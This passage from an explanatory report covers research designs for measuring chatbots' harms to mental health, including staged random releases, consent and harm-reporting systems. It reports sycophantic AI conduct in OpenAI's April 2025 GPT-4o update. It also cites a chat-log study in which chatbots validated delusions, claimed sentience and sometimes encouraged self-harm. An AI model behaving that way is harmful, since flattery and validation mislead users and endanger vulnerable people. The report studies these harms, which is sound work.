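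Researchers can also study a particular use or feature instead of chatbots in general. Only about half of American adults use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of adults use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had ever sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Researchers who started a cohort now could therefore still measure most people before they first confided in a chatbot. To study a new feature such as long-term memory, researchers would compare people who have it with people who use the same chatbot without it. But if only paying customers get the feature, their income and enthusiasm could explain any difference between the groups.

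Researchers could also compare countries where a product launches early with countries where it launches later. They could survey people in both groups before the first launch and compare the changes, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. Launch dates alone are a poor guide to exposure, because other chatbots may already be popular in the later countries. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) also finds that the length and frequency of teenagers' use vary between countries. The number of countries matters more than the number of people surveyed, since a recession or a new school policy in one of only two countries could produce the whole difference.

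### How long slow harms take to appear

A study of social media shows how long the delay can be. Researchers in Melbourne recruited children through schools in 2012 and surveyed almost 1,200 of them every year from age 9 to 19. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, June 2026) reports that adolescents who used social media for at least two hours a day had a higher risk of depressive symptoms and poor well-being a year later. The risk was greatest for girls aged 12 and 13, according to Neuroscience News' *Two Hours of Daily Social Media Linked to Teen Depression*. Australia had already restricted young people's access to social media before the results were published.

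Part of the fourteen years was avoidable. Children who were 9 in 2012 turned 13 in 2016, so researchers could have reached the finding about young girls by about 2018 if they had analysed each survey as it came in. Researchers studying chatbots could report effects of this kind two or three years after enrolling 12-year-olds if they published results yearly.

Harms that accumulate take longer to appear in full. In the example of the 1,000 people, the gap between universal use and no use grows from 10 points after four months to almost 20 after a year, and eventually levels off at 25. A four-month study would find less than half of the full effect in this example, but nobody knows how quickly real effects would accumulate.

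How long a study of couples must run depends on how often couples separate and how soon chatbot use causes harm. Suppose 5% of couples separate each year and heavy chatbot use raises the figure to 6%. A one-year study would need about 8,100 couples per group to detect the difference. After five years, about 22.6% of the comparison group and 26.6% of the heavy-use group would have separated, so about 1,830 couples per group would be enough. But if the harm begins only in the third year, a one-year study of any size would miss it.

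Long studies also lose participants. A cohort that keeps 80% of its members each year has 33% left after five years and 11% after ten. If it keeps 95% each year, it still has 60% after ten years, so spending money on staying in touch with members may be worth more than spending it on a larger first survey.

Researchers who began following couples in 2027 could estimate by 2032 how several years of chatbot use had affected those couples. However, the couples would have used a series of different products over that time, most of which would no longer be available.

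## Releasing a product in random stages

People in a cohort study decide whether to use a chatbot, so users and non-users differ from the start. A company launching a new product can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets it first. Many companies already release products in stages, but they usually set the order by price, country or age.

### How companies stage releases now

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026. Personal accounts could get them only with ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Some Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, tested Dots in November, and the rest got them on December 2. That day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their release in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where regulatory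 approval had taken longer.

Meta moved faster with Muse, a rival agent. It launched Muse on September 8 for American adults only (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Muse had reached Britain by November 24 (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*, 2026).

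Each launch temporarily left some people without the product. Most Plus subscribers waited about two months for Dots, and Britons waited eleven weeks for Muse. But neither group would make a fair comparison. Someone who pays $100 a month for ChatGPT probably earns more and already uses it more than someone who pays $20. Comparing only two countries is also unreliable, as in a cohort study. The groups also disappear quickly. Since December 2, the ChatGPT users without Dots have mostly been people on cheaper plans, and many of them can get Muse for free.

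Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people use them. Both are good reasons to choose the first users by lottery. If OpenAI can serve only a tenth of the Plus subscribers who want Dots, choosing that tenth at random takes no more computing power than choosing it any other way. While the rest wait, the company can compare them with the subscribers who got Dots, since only chance determined who was in each group.

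### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A random comparison is not very useful if the company measures the wrong things, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of the sycophantic update. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

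Nobody had explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results of the automated and A/B tests and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Staff completed the release on Friday, April 25, and monitored usage and feedback for the next two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

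The A/B test missed the problem because flattery can improve users' ratings and preferences. Usage is just as ambiguous, since it goes up if a chatbot becomes more helpful, but also if people start messaging it on evenings when they used to see friends. Agents make usage even harder to interpret. Dots keep working between chats, so people could come to depend on them more while spending less time in the app. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that technology companies' A/B tests are usually much shorter than medical trials, so they also miss slow effects.

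OpenAI could have looked for sycophancy in the same A/B test by having software count the replies that endorsed an impulsive or unwise decision. If the update raised the share of conversations with such a reply from 5% to 6%, the test would need about 8,100 conversations per group, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a product with 500 million weekly users, even a small test could supply that many. A loneliness survey would have taken weeks rather than days.

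After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. Volunteers may well notice a strange new personality, but without a comparison group, their answers can't show whether the new version makes people lonelier. OpenAI could solve this by giving the new version to a random half of the volunteers and surveying all of them.

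### Individual holdout groups

In the simplest random release, a company withholds the new product from a randomly chosen group of users and surveys both them and people who have it. Two equal groups of 1,568 are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD with 80% power, but the groups don't have to be equal. If k people with the product answer the survey for every person without it,

n held out = (1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + 1/k) / d².

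With k = 9 and d = 0.1, the company needs answers from 871 people without the product and 7,840 with it. It surveys more people in total but makes far fewer of them wait.

The company should compare everyone who got access, including people who never opened the product, with everyone who did not. Including only those who used it would reintroduce self-selection. Comparing the full groups measures the effect of offering the product, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

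People in the holdout group may also use a competitor's product. Suppose that Dots make people 0.1 SD lonelier and that a fifth of the people waiting for them use Muse instead, with the same effect. The measured difference shrinks to 0.08 SD, and the study needs 2,450 people per group instead of 1,568. Researchers should therefore ask both groups whether they use other chatbots and agents.

### Spillover and the randomisation of schools or regions

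A chatbot can also affect people who don't use it, which researchers call spillover. Suppose a chatbot makes each user 0.06 SD lonelier and makes the user's partner 0.04 SD lonelier, because the couple talk less. If a company gives the chatbot to a random half of individuals, about half of the people in each group have a partner who uses it. The harm from partners' use is the same in both groups and cancels out, so the trial finds an effect of 0.06 SD. Once everyone has the chatbot, the effect is 0.10 SD. The company would have found the full effect if it had assigned couples together.

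Spillover can extend well beyond the household. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment with data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining.

A company can include such effects by randomising whole clusters, such as schools or regions. This requires more people because members of a cluster resemble one another. If researchers survey 50 people in each school and 1% of the variation in loneliness lies between schools (an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01), the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49, called the design effect. Each group then needs about 2,336 people instead of 1,568, or 47 schools per group and 94 in all.

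Surveying more people in each school helps only up to a point. With m people per school and an intra-cluster correlation of ρ,

schools per group = 1,568 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

With 500 people per school, the study still needs 19 schools per group, and adding more people per school can't bring that number below 16. A company that launches in one country and holds back another therefore can't make up for having only two clusters by surveying millions of people. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* examined 85 reports of trials that randomised clusters. Of these, 71 gave a sample size calculation, but only 59 took the design effect into account.

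Assigning the product by cluster doesn't prevent all spillover either, because students have friends at other schools and talk to people online. Researchers can measure part of the spillover by varying the share of students who get the product at each school. For example, they can give it to no one in some schools and to a random half of students in others, then compare the students without it in both kinds of school to find the effect of other people's use.

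### The stepped wedge

Few companies would want to keep a product out of half of their regions indefinitely. In a stepped wedge trial, every region starts with the old product and switches to the new one at a time set by lot, until all of them have it. A company with 100 regions could put 25 in each group:

| Regions | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
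| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Researchers can compare different groups in the same quarter, or the same group before and after it gets the chatbot. Before-and-after comparisons are more precise, because a region differs less from its own past than from other regions. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, this makes a stepped wedge trial more efficient than an ordinary cluster trial.

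However, each group uses the old product before the new one, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of the product. Suppose the product has no effect, but average loneliness rises everywhere from 2.0 in summer to 2.1 in autumn. If Group C switches in October, the product appears to raise its loneliness by 0.1 points. Group D, which is still waiting, shows the same rise, so comparing the two groups in autumn correctly shows no effect. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found that only six of ten published analyses reported the trend over time, and one did not adjust for it. Chatbot studies need this adjustment more than most, because people's use of other AI products is also growing.

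In this schedule, Group D, the last group, gets the product nine months after Group A, so a harm that takes a year to appear would never show up in a comparison between groups. To detect such a harm, the company would need longer steps or a small permanent holdout group. If it released a product as quickly as OpenAI released Dots, each of the four steps could last only about two weeks.

Researchers disagree about when it is right to make people wait. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes the design as particularly suitable when researchers expect the intervention to do more good than harm, since everyone eventually gets it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who hardly doubt the benefit cannot ethically justify delaying it mainly to measure it. But it accepts the design when the main purpose is to deliver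 the benefit and a phased launch is inevitable. The launch of Dots fits that exception, since OpenAI says that efficiency improvements allowed it to include Plus subscribers.

With a chatbot, the more serious risk is that the product does harm and the company still releases it to everyone on schedule. The company should therefore decide each step based on the results so far.

### Random invitations

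OpenAI now offers Dots to all Plus subscribers, so it can no longer withhold them from some subscribers without removing a feature they already have. It can still randomise who gets an invitation to use Dots, such as a message explaining what they do. Researchers could then compare everyone assigned to get the message with everyone who was not, whether or not they used Dots.

Suppose that 50% of the invited group use Dots, compared with 20% of the others, and that the invited group ends up 0.03 SD lonelier on average. If the invitation affected only the extra 30%, their loneliness must have risen by

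0.03 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.1 SD.

Researchers could use this same division to study Character.AI's age limit, and it depends on several assumptions. The invitation must affect loneliness only by getting people to use the product. A large cash reward or a message that begins "Feeling lonely?" might violate this assumption. The invitation must also not put off anyone who would otherwise have used Dots, and the people who accept it must not affect those who never received it.

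The estimate also applies only to the people whom the invitation persuaded to use Dots. It leaves out the 20% who would have used it anyway, who may be the most enthusiastic users and the most likely to become dependent. Dilution also means the study needs a larger sample, since detecting a difference of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group, 11 times as many as detecting 0.1 SD.

The position of a button can also invite people to try a product. OpenAI's redesigned mobile app has a tab for Dots at the bottom of the screen. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, set hers up after tapping the tab one day. OpenAI could have shown the tab to a random half of subscribers a few months before the others, at almost no cost. It would have to leave the rest of the app unchanged, because a new layout might also change how people use ChatGPT in other ways.

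### Repeated checks and stopping rules

During a staged release, a company will want to check the results often so that it can stop early if the product is doing harm. But every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a product has no effect and the company tests for one at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the roughly 23% for five independent tests because each check includes the data from the previous ones.

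Medical researchers deal with this by choosing a stricter threshold before a trial starts. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% over five checks, they can require a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every check, instead of 1.96. This takes about 23% more people for the same power. They can also start with a very strict threshold of 4.56 standard errors and relax it to 2.04 by the last check, which takes only about 3% more people but is much less likely to stop a trial early. For a suspected harm, the constant threshold seems better, because each delay exposes more people.

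Repeated checks are also a problem when a company tries to show that a product is safe. Suppose it plans to expand the release once the confidence interval for the harm falls below a chosen margin. If it checks every week and expands at the first favourable result, a harmful product has many chances to pass by luck. The company should stop the release if any planned check shows harm, but expand it only on a date set in advance, after enough people have used the product for long enough.

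The rule should also specify the outcome, who makes the decision and what happens next. Pausing the release does little harm, whereas withdrawing the product may distress people who have become attached to it, so withdrawal should require stronger evidence. OpenAI withdrew its April update quickly without describing any such rule, but the change in the model's personality was easy to notice. A rise in loneliness of 0.1 SD is too small for individual users to notice and complain about, so a company without a survey and a threshold would probably continue the release.

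### Consent

The best-known dispute about consent in a product experiment concerns a Facebook study from January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then both at Cornell University, altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week. For some users, Facebook randomly left out 10% to 90% of friends' posts containing positive words, and for others it did the same with negative words. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts regardless of content.

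People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts (an effect of 0.02 SD) and slightly more negative words. They also wrote 3.3% fewer words in total. The experiment measured only what people wrote, so it can't show whether anyone became depressed.

When the paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2014, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study's ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The researchers argued in the paper that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had carried it out for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted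 that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow federal rules on human-subjects research, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. Kramer later wrote that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*.

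Defenders of product experiments reply that releasing an untested product to everyone is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. Michelle Meyer, who researches attitudes to experiments, argues in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, decisions depend on the intuitions of whoever runs the company or hospital. Reaching such a position, she argues, doesn't give people advance knowledge of what works.

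Meyer and her colleagues found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even if they would accept either policy for everyone. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion". Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disagreed. When they corrected a statistical problem in the work of Meyer's team, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worse option. Meyer's team responded with five preregistered studies in which each participant judged both the policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Is randomization repugnant?*, concluded that people can object to an experiment while approving of both options.

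The defenders' reply is convincing when a company would otherwise release the new version to everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI did not announce its update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A random release would have exposed fewer people to the same version. The reply is weaker for the Facebook study, which removed friends' posts to see how people would react. Nobody had proposed removing them for everyone. Releasing a version at random also doesn't entitle a company to collect sensitive information, such as how lonely users are or whether their conversations show signs of suicidal thoughts.

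A company could tell all its users that it releases new features to them in random order and let them keep the old version if they prefer. Before assigning users to groups at random, it should ask separately for consent to surveys and to the analysis of conversations. If it asked afterwards, people who had received a warmer chatbot might be more willing to take part, and the two groups would no longer be alike. For teenagers, it would need their parents' consent as well as their own.

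Consent is hardest to obtain from people affected by someone else's use. A student can refuse a chatbot but can't prevent her classmates from having one, and a husband may not know that his wife's chatbot is part of a trial. A company that randomises schools should get each school's agreement and notify families. In a study of couples, both partners should consent before being randomly assigned.

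## Collecting reports of serious harm as release proceeds

Even in a large staged release, few people will develop delusions or attempt suicide, and those who do are unlikely to fill in a survey afterwards. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, because most drug trials are too small to reveal a side effect that harms one patient in 50,000. They therefore keep monitoring a drug for harmful effects, a practice called pharmacovigilance, for as long as it is on sale.

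### From a suspicion to a controlled study

Suppose a psychiatrist suspects that a drug has made a patient psychotic and reports this to the regulator. Staff code the event with a standard medical dictionary, so that "hearing voices" and "auditory hallucinations" count as the same event. Software searches the database for products with an unusually large share of reports about one event. When it flags a product, clinicians read the original reports and judge whether the product could plausibly be the cause. They ask whether the patient took the drug before the symptoms began, what else could explain them, and whether the patient improved after stopping. If the clinicians still suspect the product, researchers test the link in a controlled study.

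The search for unusual shares is called disproportionality analysis. One of its simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio, which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, calculate from a table like this one:

| | Delusions | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 30 | b = 570 | 600 |
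| Other products | c = 40 | d = 3,960 | 4,000 |

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 600) / (40 / 4,000) = 5% / 1% = 5.

A common rule flags a product if it has at least three reports of the event, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Product X passes easily, with a chi-square of about 53. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio is 3.1 to 8.0.

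The ratio divides by the number of reports, because the people who file them don't know how many people use the product without trouble. It therefore doesn't show that people who use Product X are five times as likely to become deluded. For example, if Product X has 100 million users and the other products have 10 million in total, Product X has 0.3 delusion reports per million users and the others have 4 per million.

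The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If an update wipes users' saved memories and 2,400 of them report it, delusions make up only 30 of 3,000 reports and the ratio drops to 1, even though the number of people reporting delusions hasn't changed. Publicity can raise the ratio. If a newspaper story instead prompts 30 more people to report old cases, the ratio rises to 9.5. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage and legal cases among the influences on reporting, along with duplicate reports and unreported events. Thirty reports would represent 300 cases if one in ten reached the database, or 3,000 if only one in a hundred did.

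A flag is therefore only a reason to investigate a product. According to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, nobody has verified the vast majority of signals found in this way. Some turn out to be wrong. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* describes a warning about suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The warning was reversed after an analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm the link.

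The method works best for rare events that drugs often cause, such as certain disturbances of heart rhythm. Delusions and suicide have many causes besides chatbots, so reports linking them to chatbots will be harder to interpret.

### What a report about a chatbot should contain

A search of academic databases and news, published in Psychiatric Times (2025), found many kinds of chatbot harm but no systematic monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration has since merged its reporting systems into one that covers medical products, food, cosmetics, tobacco and other products, but general-purpose chatbots are not listed among them.

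The closest thing to a reporting system is an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from the form, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew the person affected. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Where people gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT memory across chats in April 2025, but the number of users was also growing.

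Asking which version people had used would have helped to separate these explanations. The form for relatives and friends asks for the platform but not for the version, a transcript or any earlier illness. The lack of a question about earlier illness probably explains why 55% of people describing themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those describing someone else.

| A report should include | Reason | Best source |
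|---|---|---|
| Product, version and settings such as memory | A chatbot can change within days and keep its name | Company |
| Dates, hours and purpose of use | Heavy use may have begun before or after the symptoms | Company's logs |
| Transcript from before and after the symptoms began | The chatbot may have encouraged the belief or challenged it | User, or company with the user's consent |
| Earlier illness, drug use, lost sleep, recent losses | These are other possible causes | Clinician |
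| Symptoms after use stopped | Improvement may suggest that use was prolonging the illness | Clinician or relative |

No single person has all this information. A person with a delusion may not recognise it as one, and all four suicides in the Human Line accounts were reported second-hand. Relatives notice sleepless nights but rarely know which version of the chatbot was used. Clinicians can learn the history if they ask, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking patients which models they use, how often, for what, and with what effect on their work and relationships. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a central platform, modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines, where users, teachers and therapists could flag cases. It would closely resemble the registries Orben and Matias want. The company could add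 the version and dates of use automatically if the user, or the family after a death, agreed to share the account.

When someone with delusions improves after she stops using a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether stopping helped. People often stop because they go into hospital, where they also get antipsychotic drugs and regular sleep. A report should therefore give the dates of last use and of every change in treatment. A clinician should rate the same symptom, such as how firmly the patient holds the belief, on the day she stops and again after, say, two and six weeks. The clinician should rate grief for the chatbot separately, since the patient may miss it badly while the delusion fades.

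If someone stops using a chatbot and improves before any change in treatment, that is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm. A relapse after returning to it is stronger evidence still, though nobody should encourage a person to return as a test. The Human Line accounts contain too little detail for such judgements. When pairs of raters judged whether a person had recovered, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.35 out of 1.

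### Incident databases, news stories and lawsuits

Two public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's database returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were duplicates or articles about chatbots in general. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

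The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, which the researchers' software counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Mengesha and colleagues then tried to work out whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous or just more popular. They estimated that American conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%. These trends may well be right, but the numbers of bad replies are probably much too high. The researchers took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that such rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimates also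 count bad replies rather than injuries.

News stories are weak evidence even about individual cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with information on evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. Suicides dominated the coverage, but counting articles means that a death reported by ten newspapers is counted ten times. Less newsworthy harms, such as losing a job because of a delusion, may not appear at all.

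A lawsuit can produce more evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over complete logs and internal records, and experts can testify about other possible causes of the harm. Until then, the complaint gives only one side's account. Many suits settle before a court has tested the evidence, and Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle cases over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Lawsuits also can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, since a family has to discover the chats and find a lawyer before it can sue.

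### Clinicians' case reports and health records

Clinicians can describe the course of an illness in more detail. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks of treatment brought little improvement. By then his parents had noticed growing secrecy, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis apparently began before the heavy chatbot use, which may have prolonged it. In the case of substance-induced mania, doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Such reports can show how a chatbot might contribute to an illness, but not how often it does.

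Researchers can look for cases more systematically by searching the records of a whole health service. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes how a team from Aarhus University searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on 53,974 patients in one Danish region. Of the 10.7 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 variant spellings. Two researchers read them and agreed that 38 patients might have come to harm. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that could help them, for example to learn about their illness or for company.

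The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose notes the team searched, but the true number harmed could be far higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. The study is even weaker evidence about cause, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that it supports the hypothesis that chatbots can do significant harm to people with mental illness. That support is weak, because some very ill patients would have mentioned a popular product even if it were harmless.

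A mention of AI in a patient's notes doesn't establish that a chatbot did harm. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* examined records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States up to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", in which conversations with AI seemed to have played a harmful part. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI without any documented use of a chatbot. People have long had delusions about new technology, so a patient's belief that an AI is watching him isn't evidence that a chatbot gave him the idea.

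In 18 of the 28 cases of "AI psychosis", raters judged that AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. In 17, the patient was having a first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. This may be because people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable, or because doctors ask more questions about a first episode. UCSF (2026) describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

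### Chat logs from delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the study of 19 users that the Virginia commission cited, has already analysed logs in detail, though without medical records. The Stanford-led team defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to search for them in 391,562 messages. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 78% of a sample they labelled by hand.

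More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages.

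Many of the users came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. Logs can help answer questions of cause because they preserve the order of events, such as whether the user or the chatbot first suggested that the chatbot was conscious. A high rate of sycophancy means little unless it is higher than in other long conversations, so researchers should compare these logs with those of people who chatted for as many hours about similar subjects and stayed well.

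### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI can search the conversations of all its users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people active in a given week show signs of three problems. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, the percentages translate into these numbers:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
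|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. They are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and that the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 0.045% of users correctly and 0.1% wrongly, or about 0.15% in all, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Moore and colleagues had the same problem when they checked 133 messages that their model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

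Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused any of this distress, because many people consider suicide or become psychotic without using a chatbot. In a 2023 US government survey, the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. To compare this with a weekly figure, one has to know how long such periods last:

share in a given week = share in a year × (weeks affected / 52).

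A yearly rate of 1.4% gives a weekly share of 0.15% if people are affected for about five and a half weeks on average. That duration is plausible, so OpenAI's figure could mean that its users are no more suicidal than anyone else. But if only one in five people planning suicide reveal it to ChatGPT, the true share among users would be 0.75%, well above what the survey suggests. Users also differ from American adults in age and country.

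A common estimate is that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder in a given year, nearly six times OpenAI's figure. The gap isn't reassuring, because many of these people have few symptoms in any one week or don't mention them to a chatbot. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has no background rate, since nobody could be attached to it before it existed.

The estimates are useful for planning services and finding people who may need help. In a randomised trial, the same software could also provide evidence about cause.

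### Linked health records and the self-controlled case series

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a risk because they leave out everyone who used a product and stayed well. In active surveillance, researchers search a whole population's health records for harms instead of waiting for reports. A chatbot company could send an independent body the dates of consenting users' chats and the chatbot versions they used, and that body would link this data to hospital records under a code instead of a name. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, records on 2 million people would contain about 600 cases a year.

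Comparing users with non-users in these records would reintroduce the confounding that affects cohort studies. The self-controlled case series avoids much of this confounding by comparing how often an event occurred in the same person's exposed and unexposed periods, and it usually includes only people who had the event (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Core Concepts*).

Suppose 260 people first went into hospital with psychosis in a year when they also received a chatbot's new memory feature, each at a different time. Researchers suspect that the risk is raised for the first eight weeks. If the feature has no effect, about 260 × 8/52 = 40 admissions should fall in those weeks. If 65 do, and 195 fall in the other 44 weeks, then

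rate ratio = (65 / 8) / (195 / 44) = 1.83,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.4. The rate of admission was 83% higher in the weeks after people got the feature. Genes, childhood and long-standing loneliness can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both periods.

Events that change within the year can still distort the comparison. A man who is becoming manic may sleep less and chat all night, so heavy use would precede his hospital admission even if it played no part in causing it. Researchers should therefore study exposures that the company sets, such as the date of an update, rather than bursts of activity by the user. It is best to assign these dates at random, as in a staged release.

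The method also needs an effect that fades and an event with a clear date. It suits a feature that unsettles people for a few weeks better than a dependence that grows over years. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day since 2023 may have no unexposed period. Delusions usually develop gradually, so a hospital admission may come weeks after they began. If the illness started before the update and the admission came after it, the researchers would wrongly attribute the illness to the update.

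The standard method doesn't work for suicide, because a person who has died can't have a later unexposed period. Researchers can instead use a case-crossover design, which compares each person's chatbot use in the week before death with their use in earlier weeks. A general rise in chatbot use would make the chatbot look dangerous even if it were harmless, so researchers also need to measure the trend among people who did not die. If worsening depression led someone to use the chatbot more in the final week, the increase would still be wrongly counted as evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death.

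None of these designs can show how many people were harmed without separate data on how many people use the product. Like other studies of rare harms, they also need many cases.

### Legal duties to report

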